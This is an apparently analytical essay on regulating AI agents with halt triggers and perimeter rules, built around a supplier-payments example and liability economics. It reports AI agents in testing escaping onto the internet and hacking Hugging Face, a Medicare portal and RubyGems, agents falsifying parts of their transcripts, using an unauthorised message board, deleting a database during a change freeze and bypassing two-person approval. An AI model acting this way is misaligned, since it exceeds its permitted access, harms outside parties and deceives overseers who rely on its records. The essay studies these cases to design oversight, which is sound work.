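# Mandatory halt triggers and perimeter rules for AI agents whose harms are hard to observe

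## AI agents, duties about results and boundaries on conduct

A perimeter rule sets fixed limits on what an activity may do, where, with what and how much. A halt trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires or causes the activity to stop when it occurs. Both are old tools of safety regulation, and they usually accompany a broader duty to avoid harm. For example, a restaurant must not make its customers ill, and in many places it must also close its kitchen when sewage backs up, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. Companies now give work to AI agents, which send messages, run code and move money, often on other people's systems. It is unclear how much of the older practice would work on these agents.

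### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with little human involvement. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes such a system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. A tool is anything the software can do at the model's request, such as searching a database or sending an email. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains that these tools let an agent take actions that a chatbot can only describe. Perez also stresses that autonomy comes in degrees. At the low end, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it. Further up, it carries out well-defined subtasks, or hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the top, it runs continuously and a person can only override it. Fixed boundaries matter most near the top, because nobody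 checks each action before it happens.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an early business trial in 2025, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. The agent found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but many of the sales would have looked ordinary one at a time, and it took a month's accounts to show the loss.

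### The model proposes, other software executes

A language model produces text, which cannot move money by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement.

A payment works roughly as follows. A programmer writes a description of a payment tool, listing the details it needs: payee, account number and amount. The model receives this description with an invoice. If it outputs a request to pay, the request is a short structured message containing the tool's name and the payment details. An ordinary program reads the message, logs in to the bank with the company's password, sends the money and passes the bank's reply back to the model. The model then produces another request or a final answer, and the loop continues until there are no more requests. All the model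 receives from the tool is its description and the bank's reply, so the password can be kept from the model entirely.

A rule can be enforced in this gap between proposal and execution. *Agentao* (2026) presents a software framework for agents that is built around this gap. The framework checks each proposed action against a set of permissions before passing it on, so a payment that fails the check is not made.

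However, the company using the agent cannot always intervene in this gap. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. Those actions are usually complete before the customer's software can detect them, so a check there would come too late. The program that executes an action also has limited information about where the request came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of other tools and even other agents may lie between a person's original instruction and the resulting action. At the end of this chain, the program receives a well-formed payment request, which has the same form whether it began with a real invoice or a forged one.

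### Who is involved

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. Often one company builds the model and another builds the agent, and the EU's AI Act separates the provider of a model from the provider of a system built on it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the model's developer usually has more technical expertise, while the deployer knows the setting better. They add that the developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting.

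An infrastructure provider supplies the services on which the agent runs or through which it acts, such as cloud computing, email or banking. An affected third party is anyone outside the arrangement whom the agent's actions affect. Third parties are hard to list beforehand when the agent works in an open environment, a setting such as the internet or a live business network where it can affect people and systems its operator has not listed. Even an agent being tested can reach an open environment. Perez relates that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

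### Kinds of rule

Regulators can require either a result or certain conduct. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* treats this as one of two basic choices. The other is whether the requirement addresses the whole problem or a single contributor to it.

An outcome-based duty is a legal duty to achieve or avoid a result that lets the regulated party choose the means. American employers, for example, must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Such a duty can shape behaviour before anything goes wrong. The National Academies give the example of maintenance staff putting out signs on wet floors, a precaution that the prospect of liability can prompt without any rule requiring signs.

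A prescriptive rule requires or forbids specific conduct, whatever the result in a particular case. A regulator could order the hazard sign directly and specify its colours. The practical difference is who works out what to do, and when. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". Policymakers set the limit in advance and checking compliance is mostly mechanical, whereas the instruction leaves drivers to judge for themselves and an official to review that judgement case by case. The limit is clearer, but it does not fully capture the real concern, because a driver doing 69 in thick fog still complies.

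Duties about results can be hard to distinguish from boundaries on conduct. A Mercatus Center paper gives an example from a 1988 court case, *Wood v. General Motors*: a requirement that the driver be able to see in the dark differs little from a requirement that the car have lights. People also use the term "performance-based" in different ways, some for limits on measured outputs, such as sulphur dioxide emissions, and others for duties to run a safety programme.

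A duty to run such a programme is management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan for them and follow it. A food manufacturer, for example, might have to identify where contamination could enter its production line, write down its controls and keep to them. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that this design can work where firms differ and their outputs are hard for regulators to monitor. According to *A System for Effective Rule Design*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Coglianese's later work, prescriptive rules suit risks that firms share and that are fairly stable from one firm to the next. AI agents fit neither description neatly, because their uses vary widely but many of them take the same few kinds of action, such as making a payment or sending an email.

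Perimeter rules are prescriptive rules that set an outer boundary and do not restrict conduct within it. For example, a weight limit on a bridge bars a lorry over the limit from crossing, even if the bridge would have held, but does not restrict what a lorry under the limit carries.

Food safety rules provide an everyday example of a halt trigger. FDA's *Food Code* (2022) is a model set of rules that the US Food and Drug Administration offers to states and localities for adoption. Its section *Ceasing Operations and Reporting* requires a food business to stop work at once and tell the authority when an emergency means that an imminent health hazard "may exist". Examples include a sewage backup, a fire or flood, a long power or water cut, and signs of a foodborne illness outbreak. The word "may" means that the owner has to stop when a hazard is possible, without waiting for proof. Under the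 Washington Administrative Code's *Imminent health hazard*, one state's version of the section, however, parts of the premises that the hazard does not affect may stay open, and the authority may let a business operate through a long power or water cut if, among other conditions, it has an approved emergency plan.

A layered rule combines an outcome-based duty with perimeter rules and halt triggers. A 2018 research paper for the UK government found that regulators rarely use goals or rules alone.

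### Kill switches and capability thresholds

A kill switch differs from a halt trigger because it provides a means of stopping but no rule on when to use it. Perez illustrates the difference with the red button beside an escalator. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught him. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. Anyone could have used the button, but the stop depended on a bystander's willingness to act. A sensor that cut the motor when something jammed the steps would be a halt trigger, as would a rule that staff must press the button whenever they see a person fall. Either one still needs a working means of stopping, so a kill switch is a component of a halt and cannot replace the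 rule.

A capability threshold is a test result above which a developer does not release a model. The tests measure what the model can do, for example whether it could help somebody build a weapon. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models works partly in this way. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it links tiers of risk to a model's capabilities, and a developer who finds the risk unacceptable has to restrict deployment or refrain from it. Such a threshold concerns what a model can do, but an agent can do harm without any dangerous capability, for example by running a vending machine at a loss. A halt trigger instead responds to events while a particular agent is at work.

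### An agent that pays suppliers

For example, a manufacturing company with a few hundred suppliers might use an agent to handle the invoices it receives by email. The agent reads them, looks up the matching orders and deliveries, requests payments and writes to suppliers when it finds a discrepancy. One firm developed the model, another built the agent around it, and the manufacturer is the deployer. The manufacturer's bank, email host and cloud company are infrastructure providers. The third parties include the suppliers and anyone whose name a fraudster uses on a false invoice.

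The company's outcome-based duty has two parts: the agent must pay only genuine debts, and it must not harm outsiders, whether by payment or by email. The company also sets two perimeter rules. First, the agent may pay only verified accounts, which an employee has confirmed by calling the supplier on a number already in the company's files. Second, further payments must wait once unreconciled payments reach a ceiling of, say, $50,000. Unreconciled payments are those that have left the bank but that staff have not yet matched to an order and a delivery.

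The halt trigger is three requests within one hour to pay unverified accounts. The payment software already refuses each request under the first perimeter rule. The third request also stops everything else the agent does, including sending emails, because repeated requests suggest that forged invoices or a fault may be causing them, which would make its other actions suspect too.

In this example, the count of refused requests is a proxy, an observable measure used in place of a harm that nobody can observe in time. It will sometimes be wrong. If three honest suppliers change banks on the same morning, the result is a false halt, a stop when nothing is wrong. If a fraudster has talked an employee into verifying a bad account, no requests are refused and the result is a missed halt, a failure to stop when something is wrong. A margin is the distance between a trigger or ceiling and the limit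 it protects. If the company could bear a loss of $60,000, the ceiling above leaves a margin of $10,000 for delays and errors in the books.

Stopping the agent does not recall a payment that the bank will send tonight. In the safe state, the halted system does no further harm, including through work it has already started, so reaching that state may require a call to the bank. The restart condition is what somebody must show, and to whom, before the agent may resume. Here, somebody might have to show the head of finance where the three requests came from.

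These boundaries delay payment to honest suppliers while staff verify accounts, and some halts will turn out to be unnecessary. The outcome-based duty already forbids every payment that the boundaries are meant to prevent, and it leaves the company free to find cheaper precautions. When do boundaries that stop the activity improve on an outcome-based duty alone?

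## What makes an agent's harm hard to observe

An outcome-based duty works only if somebody finds out about the outcome. With an AI agent, a person has to notice the damage, connect it to the agent and tell someone who can act on it. In 2026 this sometimes took months, even when the agents had done most of the damage within days.

### Three intrusions in 2026

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after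 a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, but staff there first saw the email the next afternoon. Australia announced the breach on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

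The attack on Hugging Face came to light much faster. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day.

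The attack on RubyGems, a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language, went unexplained the longest. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, date the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems blocked new sign-ups for four days. Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own.

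| Intrusion | Agents acted | Affected organisation noticed | Somebody traced it to OpenAI's agents | Public learned of OpenAI's role | Days from act to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | By 12 August (OpenAI) | 24 September | 97 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | 20 July (OpenAI) | 21 July | 10 |
| RubyGems | 5 May–18 June, mostly 11–12 May | 12 May | By 11 September (outside researchers) | 11 September | 123 |

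The last column counts from the start of the main activity, which for RubyGems is 11 May. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and then at least another 29 to tell the agency concerned, so better detection would have removed only part of the delay.

All three intrusions involved agents in training or under test. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that a model had hacked external systems during testing, its fourth such disclosure. According to The Insider's late-September Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during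 tests in May, and Google has acknowledged it.

Agents in ordinary use have also done damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents involving deployed agents. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a company founder's working database during a freeze on changes. That year Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. In one respect, an agent is easier to investigate while it is being tested, because its developer runs it and can search the logs afterwards. Once a customer runs the agent, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure providers may each hold only some of the records.

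### Harm that comes late

Some harm is hard to observe because it happens only after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers is tricked into emailing one supplier's bank details and recent invoices to an impostor. Nobody loses money that day, and the manufacturer's accounts balance. Two months later, the impostor uses the documents to send convincing forged invoices to that supplier's other customers. By then, the manufacturer may have no reason to look at the email again.

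Stolen credentials work in much the same way. In May the agents on RubyGems tried to steal users' API keys, which programs use as passwords. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that RubyGems patched the flaw they used more than two months later. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents obtained any keys. A thief can keep a working key for a long time before using it, so a week without visible misuse is poor evidence that the attempt failed. Hugging Face urged its users to replace their access tokens even though it had found no evidence of access to customer data.

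Harm that happens late is different from harm that is discovered late. The Medicare agent had already taken the files on 19 June, and a better alarm on the portal could have revealed the break-in that morning. When the manufacturer's agent emailed the impostor, the loss had not happened yet, so no alarm on the manufacturer's bank account would have shown anything that day.

### Harm spread thinly

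Harm can also be large in total but too small for any one victim to pursue. Suppose the payments agent misreads a contract term and deducts an early-payment discount of $15 a month from each of 300 suppliers, none of whom agreed to it. The suppliers lose $54,000 a year in total, but each loses only $180, and many would write that off rather than argue with a customer.

The error would not stand out in the manufacturer's accounts, because it makes the company slightly richer. Somebody could find it by comparing deductions across all the suppliers, but only the manufacturer has the figures. A supplier who complained would probably get $15 back and an apology, and the clerk handling the complaint would have no particular reason to check the other 299.

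None of the three intrusions was of this kind. This is weak evidence about how common thinly spread harm is, because intrusions set off alarms and attract investigators, while a wrong $15 deduction does neither.

### Harm to outsiders

A deployer normally watches its own systems and hears from its own staff and customers. An agent in an open environment can harm outsiders who may not know that an agent exists. For example, a fraudster might send a manufacturer a false invoice in the name of a small engineering firm. The manufacturer's payments agent might notice a discrepancy and email the real firm to accuse it of double billing. The firm, which has never dealt with the manufacturer, might well delete the message as spam, and the manufacturer would then never learn that its agent was sending accusations to strangers.

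Wang and colleagues found cases in which agents harmed people who had never used them. The Chinese customers who lost their cloud service had no contact with Kiro. They could see that the service was down, but not that an agent had bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes. The RubyGems flood similarly affected programmers who tried to register that week and found sign-ups closed.

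Information can travel just as badly from the developer to the people affected. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for how it handled its response.

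### Harm seen but not traced to the agent

RubyGems noticed the flood of packages almost immediately. A member of its security team called it a major malicious attack, and security companies named it the GemStuffer campaign. They could not work out its purpose, because the packages were fetching publicly available information from British local government websites.

Kitts and colleagues traced the packages to OpenAI using only public evidence. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen those names. Willison finds it more convincing that the packages used similar tricks to fetch similar files to those used by agents that had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that 49 of the files were identical. OpenAI's confirmation settled where the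 packages came from, but Kitts and colleagues could not establish why the agents chose this method because they had no access to the agents' reasoning.

RubyGems reopened registration on 16 May. Agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. RubyGems could delete packages and close registration again, but without attribution it did not know whom to ask to stop the agents.

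At Hugging Face, investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, but they could not identify the model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI, which had the model, did not know about the attack. The attack was linked to OpenAI's model only after OpenAI found suspicious activity on its own network and contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

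Attribution can also fail inside a single company. Suppose the manufacturer's staff find that $8,000 has gone to an unknown account. If the payment software and the accounts clerks share one bank login, the bank's record looks the same whether the agent, a clerk or a thief with the password sent the money. A separate login for the agent would let staff tell whether the agent sent it, but not what led the agent to do so.

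### Incomplete or misleading records

Investigators often start with the agent's own records, which may be false or incomplete. A payments agent might log that it checked an invoice against the delivery note when it never opened the note. Or the log might be accurate but omit the email that persuaded the agent to treat an invoice as urgent. In both cases, a reviewer who reads only the log would see nothing wrong with the payment.

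After the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from the investigators' data.

Agents can also record their actions honestly. The Replit agent reported that it had deleted the database without permission, and on RubyGems, one agent left a comment in its code calling the program a "malicious crawler". But a reviewer cannot tell an honest record from a false one by reading it, and needs evidence from another source, such as a bank statement or a call to the supplier. Likewise, OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records in Australia comes from its own review, which is only as reliable as the logs it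 used.

Complete records do not help if nobody reads them, or if the people who read them do not pass on what they find. OpenAI's review in the Medicare case went back almost two months. Around 26 May, before the Hugging Face attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not recognise the board's significance in early July.

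### Slow drift

In all the cases so far, someone who looked at the right action at the right time could have seen that it was wrong. Slow drift is harder to observe because each action passes inspection and the harm comes from the sequence, as with many of the vending machine agent's sales.

Suppose the payments agent accepts a supplier's monthly invoice if it is within 3% of the previous one, and the supplier raises its price by 2% every month without being entitled to. After a year, a $1,000 invoice has grown to $1,000 × 1.02¹², or about $1,268. The agent has followed its instructions all twelve times and overpaid by about $1,680 in total. With a hundred such suppliers, the loss would be $168,000. The check misses the increases because it compares each invoice with last month's, which is already too high after the first increase. Comparing with the original contract price would expose the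 increase by the second month, and software that detects drift also needs a fixed reference like this.

People's attention can also drift. Wang and colleagues report incidents in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. They also cite earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them with too little scrutiny. A clerk who has approved 500 correct payments in a row is likely to look less closely at the next one, so the agent's good record is part of why nobody notices when it goes wrong.

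### What incident databases leave out

Researchers usually use incident databases to estimate how often agents cause harm. Wang and colleagues used two of the largest, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. Both collect publicly reported cases, and each entry links to media reports. This creates a selection bias toward sudden failures with an obvious culprit, and a harm such as a year of small overpayments probably goes unrecorded.

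When that count was made on 17 June, RubyGems had already suffered its flood and the press had covered it. But nobody had publicly connected the flood with OpenAI, so a database editor who had read every article about it would still have had no reason to record an AI incident.

Incident databases miss even some publicly known incidents. Wang and colleagues took 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database that had "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method can be applied here. The AI Incident Database contains 6 of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of about 53 (16 ÷ 0.3), of which the two databases together list 30.

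The estimate of 53 is almost certainly too low. The method assumes that the two databases collect incidents independently and that every incident is equally likely to be recorded. But both databases rely on news coverage, so a famous incident tends to appear in both and an obscure one in neither. The method also can't account for incidents that nobody noticed, because they have no chance of appearing in either database.

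The number of recorded incidents equals the number that happened multiplied by the share that somebody noticed, traced to an agent and reported. Thirty records would mean 60 incidents if half were recorded, or 3,000 if 1% were. That share can't be determined from the databases. They also don't count what agents did without incident, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Perez coded 1,213 incidents for whether anyone stopped the system, and that data has the same limitations.

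Trends in reported incidents are also unreliable, because a rise may reflect more harm or more searching. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, so an incident from June entered the public record in September. Willison asked how many similar incidents remain undiscovered, which can't be determined by counting the known ones.

Databases can still show what kinds of failure occur. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds. They then checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted those kinds. This is good evidence that the list covers failures reported in the press, but much weaker evidence that it covers unreported ones.

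Estimating unseen harm requires a sample drawn from all of the agent's actions, including those nobody complained about. The manufacturer could pick 100 of last month's payments at random and check each one by calling the supplier and inspecting the goods. If all 100 were correct, the true error rate would probably be below 3%, since at 3% a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A company making 5,000 payments a month could get that result and still have made more than 100 bad ones.

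## Why a duty about results may need a second layer

A duty about results works by threat. A company that has to pay for the harm its agent does has a reason to prevent that harm, and it can choose the cheapest way of doing so. The argument for adding fixed boundaries is that this threat weakens when harm is hard to see. It has five steps:

1. A company responds to the penalty it expects, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
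2. When few people can notice the harm or trace it, that chance is small.
3. The law can raise the penalty to compensate, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.
4. Some harm is permanent, so a payment afterwards does not put it right.
5. The law should therefore also limit conduct beforehand.

The idea of an expected penalty, best known from economist Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime, implies that a heavier fine can make up for a lower chance of getting caught. Shavell (1983) used similar reasoning for accidents in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. He argues that the threat of having to pay may be too weak because the company may lack the money or nobody may sue. Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, if the harm appears only after many years, or if each of them has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Harm from AI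 agents can have all three features.

### What the company expects to pay

In Shavell's model, a company decides how much to spend on care, x. Its aim is to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is spending on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises. The harm is h, the chance that somebody sues is q, and the company's assets are y, so min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h, which counts all of the harm. The company therefore takes too little care if some harm doesn't lead to a lawsuit or if the harm exceeds its assets.

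Suppose the manufacturer's payments agent will cost suppliers $1 million in total unless the company introduces a check that costs $400,000. The check would save $600,000 overall. But there is only a 5% chance that anyone will trace the losses to the agent. If the company has to pay $1 million in compensation only when the losses are traced, its expected payment without the check is $50,000, so it saves money by not introducing the check.

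In theory, a fine of $20 million would solve the problem, since 5% of $20 million is $1 million. But if the company is worth only $5 million, raising the fine above that amount makes no difference.

| Penalty for a $1 million harm | Most that a company worth $5 million can pay | Expected penalty at a 5% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
| $5 million | $5 million | $250,000 |
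| $20 million | $5 million | $250,000 |

The company still saves $150,000 by skipping the check. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a company short of assets may take too little care and may also take up an activity that it would avoid if it had to bear all the losses. This company might automate its payments when keeping the clerks would be better for everyone.

The 5% figure is invented, and a regulator would have trouble finding the real one because incident databases do not show what share of harm goes unnoticed. The right fine would be $50 million if the true chance were 2%, and $10 million if it were 10%.

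A large AI developer could pay any of these fines, so limited assets are a problem mainly for small deployers and for very large harms. The low chance of detection affects companies of every size.

Permanent harm adds less to the argument for a second layer than it seems to. If an agent emails a supplier's bank details to an impostor, no fine can undo the leak, but a company that expected to pay the full cost would still try to prevent it. Permanence matters most when the expected penalty is too low, because the company may then be careless and nobody can repair the harm.

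### What a rule about conduct changes

Inspectors can detect a breach of a conduct rule more easily than harm, because they do not have to find a victim or prove that the agent caused a loss. Suppose the law requires the company to run the $400,000 check, and an inspector who reads the payment records has a 50% chance of noticing if the company skips it. A fine of $1 million, which the company can afford, then creates an expected penalty of $500,000, more than the check costs.

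This only helps if the check prevents the harm and the company cannot easily evade it. The law could also try other remedies first. Shavell considers several in his 1986 article, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for other parties connected with the company, and criminal penalties. With compulsory insurance, a company's own assets no longer limit what victims can recover. But an insurer that pays $1 million in compensation 5% of the time needs a premium of only about $50,000, so insurance alone does not correct for harm that nobody traces. It can even make matters worse, because a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is.

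Making the developer liable as well would bring in a company with more money. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the added party can control what the party causing harm does. A developer can change the model but may know little about how the manufacturer verifies bank accounts. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose, but they too work only if someone discovers what happened.

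Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Regulation is the better choice on the second and third factors when deployers are small and harm is hidden, because small deployers may be unable to pay and hidden harm is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. The first factor often favours liability, because a manufacturer knows its own suppliers better than any official does. The fourth also tends to favour liability, because courts act only when someone brings a claim, while inspectors have to visit even companies that have done no harm.

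### How duties about results soften in practice

The calculation above assumes that regulators enforce a duty about results as written. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that they do. Their research, which Microsoft funded, covers UK rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. Data protection and UK financial rules require companies to achieve certain results, and in theory the reason for a failure doesn't matter. Regulators have not accepted AI autonomy as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence.

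Guidance and enforcement policy soften the duty. Regulators publish advice on how to comply, and their policies often state or imply that a company that followed the advice need only fix the problem for the future. Regulators also expect companies to have risk management systems, and because no such system can prevent every failure, a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. According to Reed and colleagues, the duty ends up close to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less than absolute. The policies do allow a severe response. The UK's Information Commissioner, for example, keeps the option of using its strongest powers immediately in serious cases. Still, a $20 million fine for a single $1 million harm looks unlikely under this approach, even for a company that could pay it.

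However, softer duties can sometimes produce more care. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs the manufacturer $150,000 and halves the expected harm. If the company is liable for all harm, the precaution cuts its expected penalty from $250,000 to $125,000. Its total expected cost is then $275,000, so it does better without the precaution. If due diligence excuses the company entirely, it takes the precaution, because it pays $150,000 instead of an expected $250,000. Shavell proves a general version of this result for a negligence rule, under which a company that has taken proper care is not liable.

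For this to work, somebody has to decide what counts as diligence. If a court held that a diligent company verifies bank accounts by telephone, it would be setting a standard of conduct, as a perimeter rule does. But the court would set it after the harm, in the few cases that reached it, and the company would have had to guess the standard beforehand.

### Choosing a type of rule

In their 2003 article, Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators should regulate results when they can measure them. If firms are similar, regulators can require the same technology or conduct from all of them. They propose management-based regulation for cases where regulators can't measure the results and firms differ.

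AI agents seem to be such a case, but payments are much the same whoever makes them. Coglianese and Lazer's test can therefore favour both a plan for the whole agent and a uniform rule for its payments.

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* argues that specific rules make most sense for conduct that happens often. A specific rule takes more work to write than a general standard but less work to use, because people have to interpret a standard each time they apply it. Under a standard, a company that makes 5,000 payments a month would have to decide 60,000 times a year what a careful payment requires, whereas the writer of a rule would need to decide this only once.

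A specific rule written too early may require the wrong thing. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with broad principles for the developers of the most advanced models, supervise those developers closely, and move toward specific rules over time. They allow that policymakers could write some requirements as rules immediately. Their advice depends on stated assumptions, including that the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

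The assumptions fit deployers less well than developers. A manufacturer with a payments agent is unlikely to invent new safety practices, and it may struggle to guess what a regulator means by "safe and secure". Regulators can also supervise a few developers of advanced models closely, but doing the same for thousands of companies that use agents is much harder. These differences are a reason to adopt specific rules for common actions, such as payments, earlier than Schuett and colleagues recommend for model development.

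### The case against fixed boundaries

The main objection is that fixed boundaries suit AI badly, as Coglianese and Crum argue in their 2025 article *Leashes, not guardrails*. A guardrail protects drivers because engineers know where the road goes, but AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to know where the barriers belong. AI systems also differ in design, training and data, so a requirement that makes one safer might do nothing for another.

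A fixed rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in an AI model. The model can still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban might stop developers from finding the problem, because they may need data on race to test for it. Even when strict barriers work, they can block useful applications that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote the rules.

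Finally, Coglianese and Crum worry that companies would treat AI rules like a road guardrail, which nobody has to watch once it is installed, and stop looking for new dangers. They prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash because the dog can explore but a person has to hold the other end. Companies would have to identify possible harms, test their systems, monitor them in use, correct problems and keep records for auditors. Coglianese and Crum argue that this may often be the only practical option where harms are hidden or hard to define, because it makes the company look for them.

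Coglianese and Crum cite evidence from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after food companies had to adopt safety plans. These results show that required planning can reduce harm. But researchers could measure the pollution and the illnesses, so the evidence is less informative about harm that almost nobody can see. Coglianese and Crum also warn that companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans on paper, and they want audits to prevent this. But an auditor who cannot observe the harm will have difficulty judging whether a well-written plan works.

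The objection is strongest against rules for AI in general, because no regulator could list every safe use of a language model. A rule that limits one action requires much less foresight. To require that an agent pay only verified accounts, a regulator has to understand payments, which banks and accountants have long experience with. The rule still applies if the agent learns a new way to interpret invoices, but it would need revision if the agent started paying by a method that did not use bank accounts.

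The worry about attention also applies less to a halt trigger than to a roadside barrier, because a halt makes a person find out what happened before the agent resumes. Relying on constant human attention has its own risks, as one of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software did not consistently identify her or predict whether their paths would cross. The car's human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. A requirement to brake for any unidentified object in the road would not have depended on the supervisor, although it would also have made the car stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

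Coglianese and Crum accept specific, fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks about self-harm. They also expect companies to set some boundaries themselves. Their objection to a layered rule is therefore mostly about how many boundaries the law should set and who should write them.

### Boundaries that companies propose

One possible compromise is to let each company propose its own boundaries and then make them legally binding. The manufacturer might propose a $50,000 ceiling on unreconciled payments, while a larger company with faster bookkeeping might justify $500,000. Food safety plans already work somewhat like this. A company sets its own limits, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and has to act when a batch misses one.

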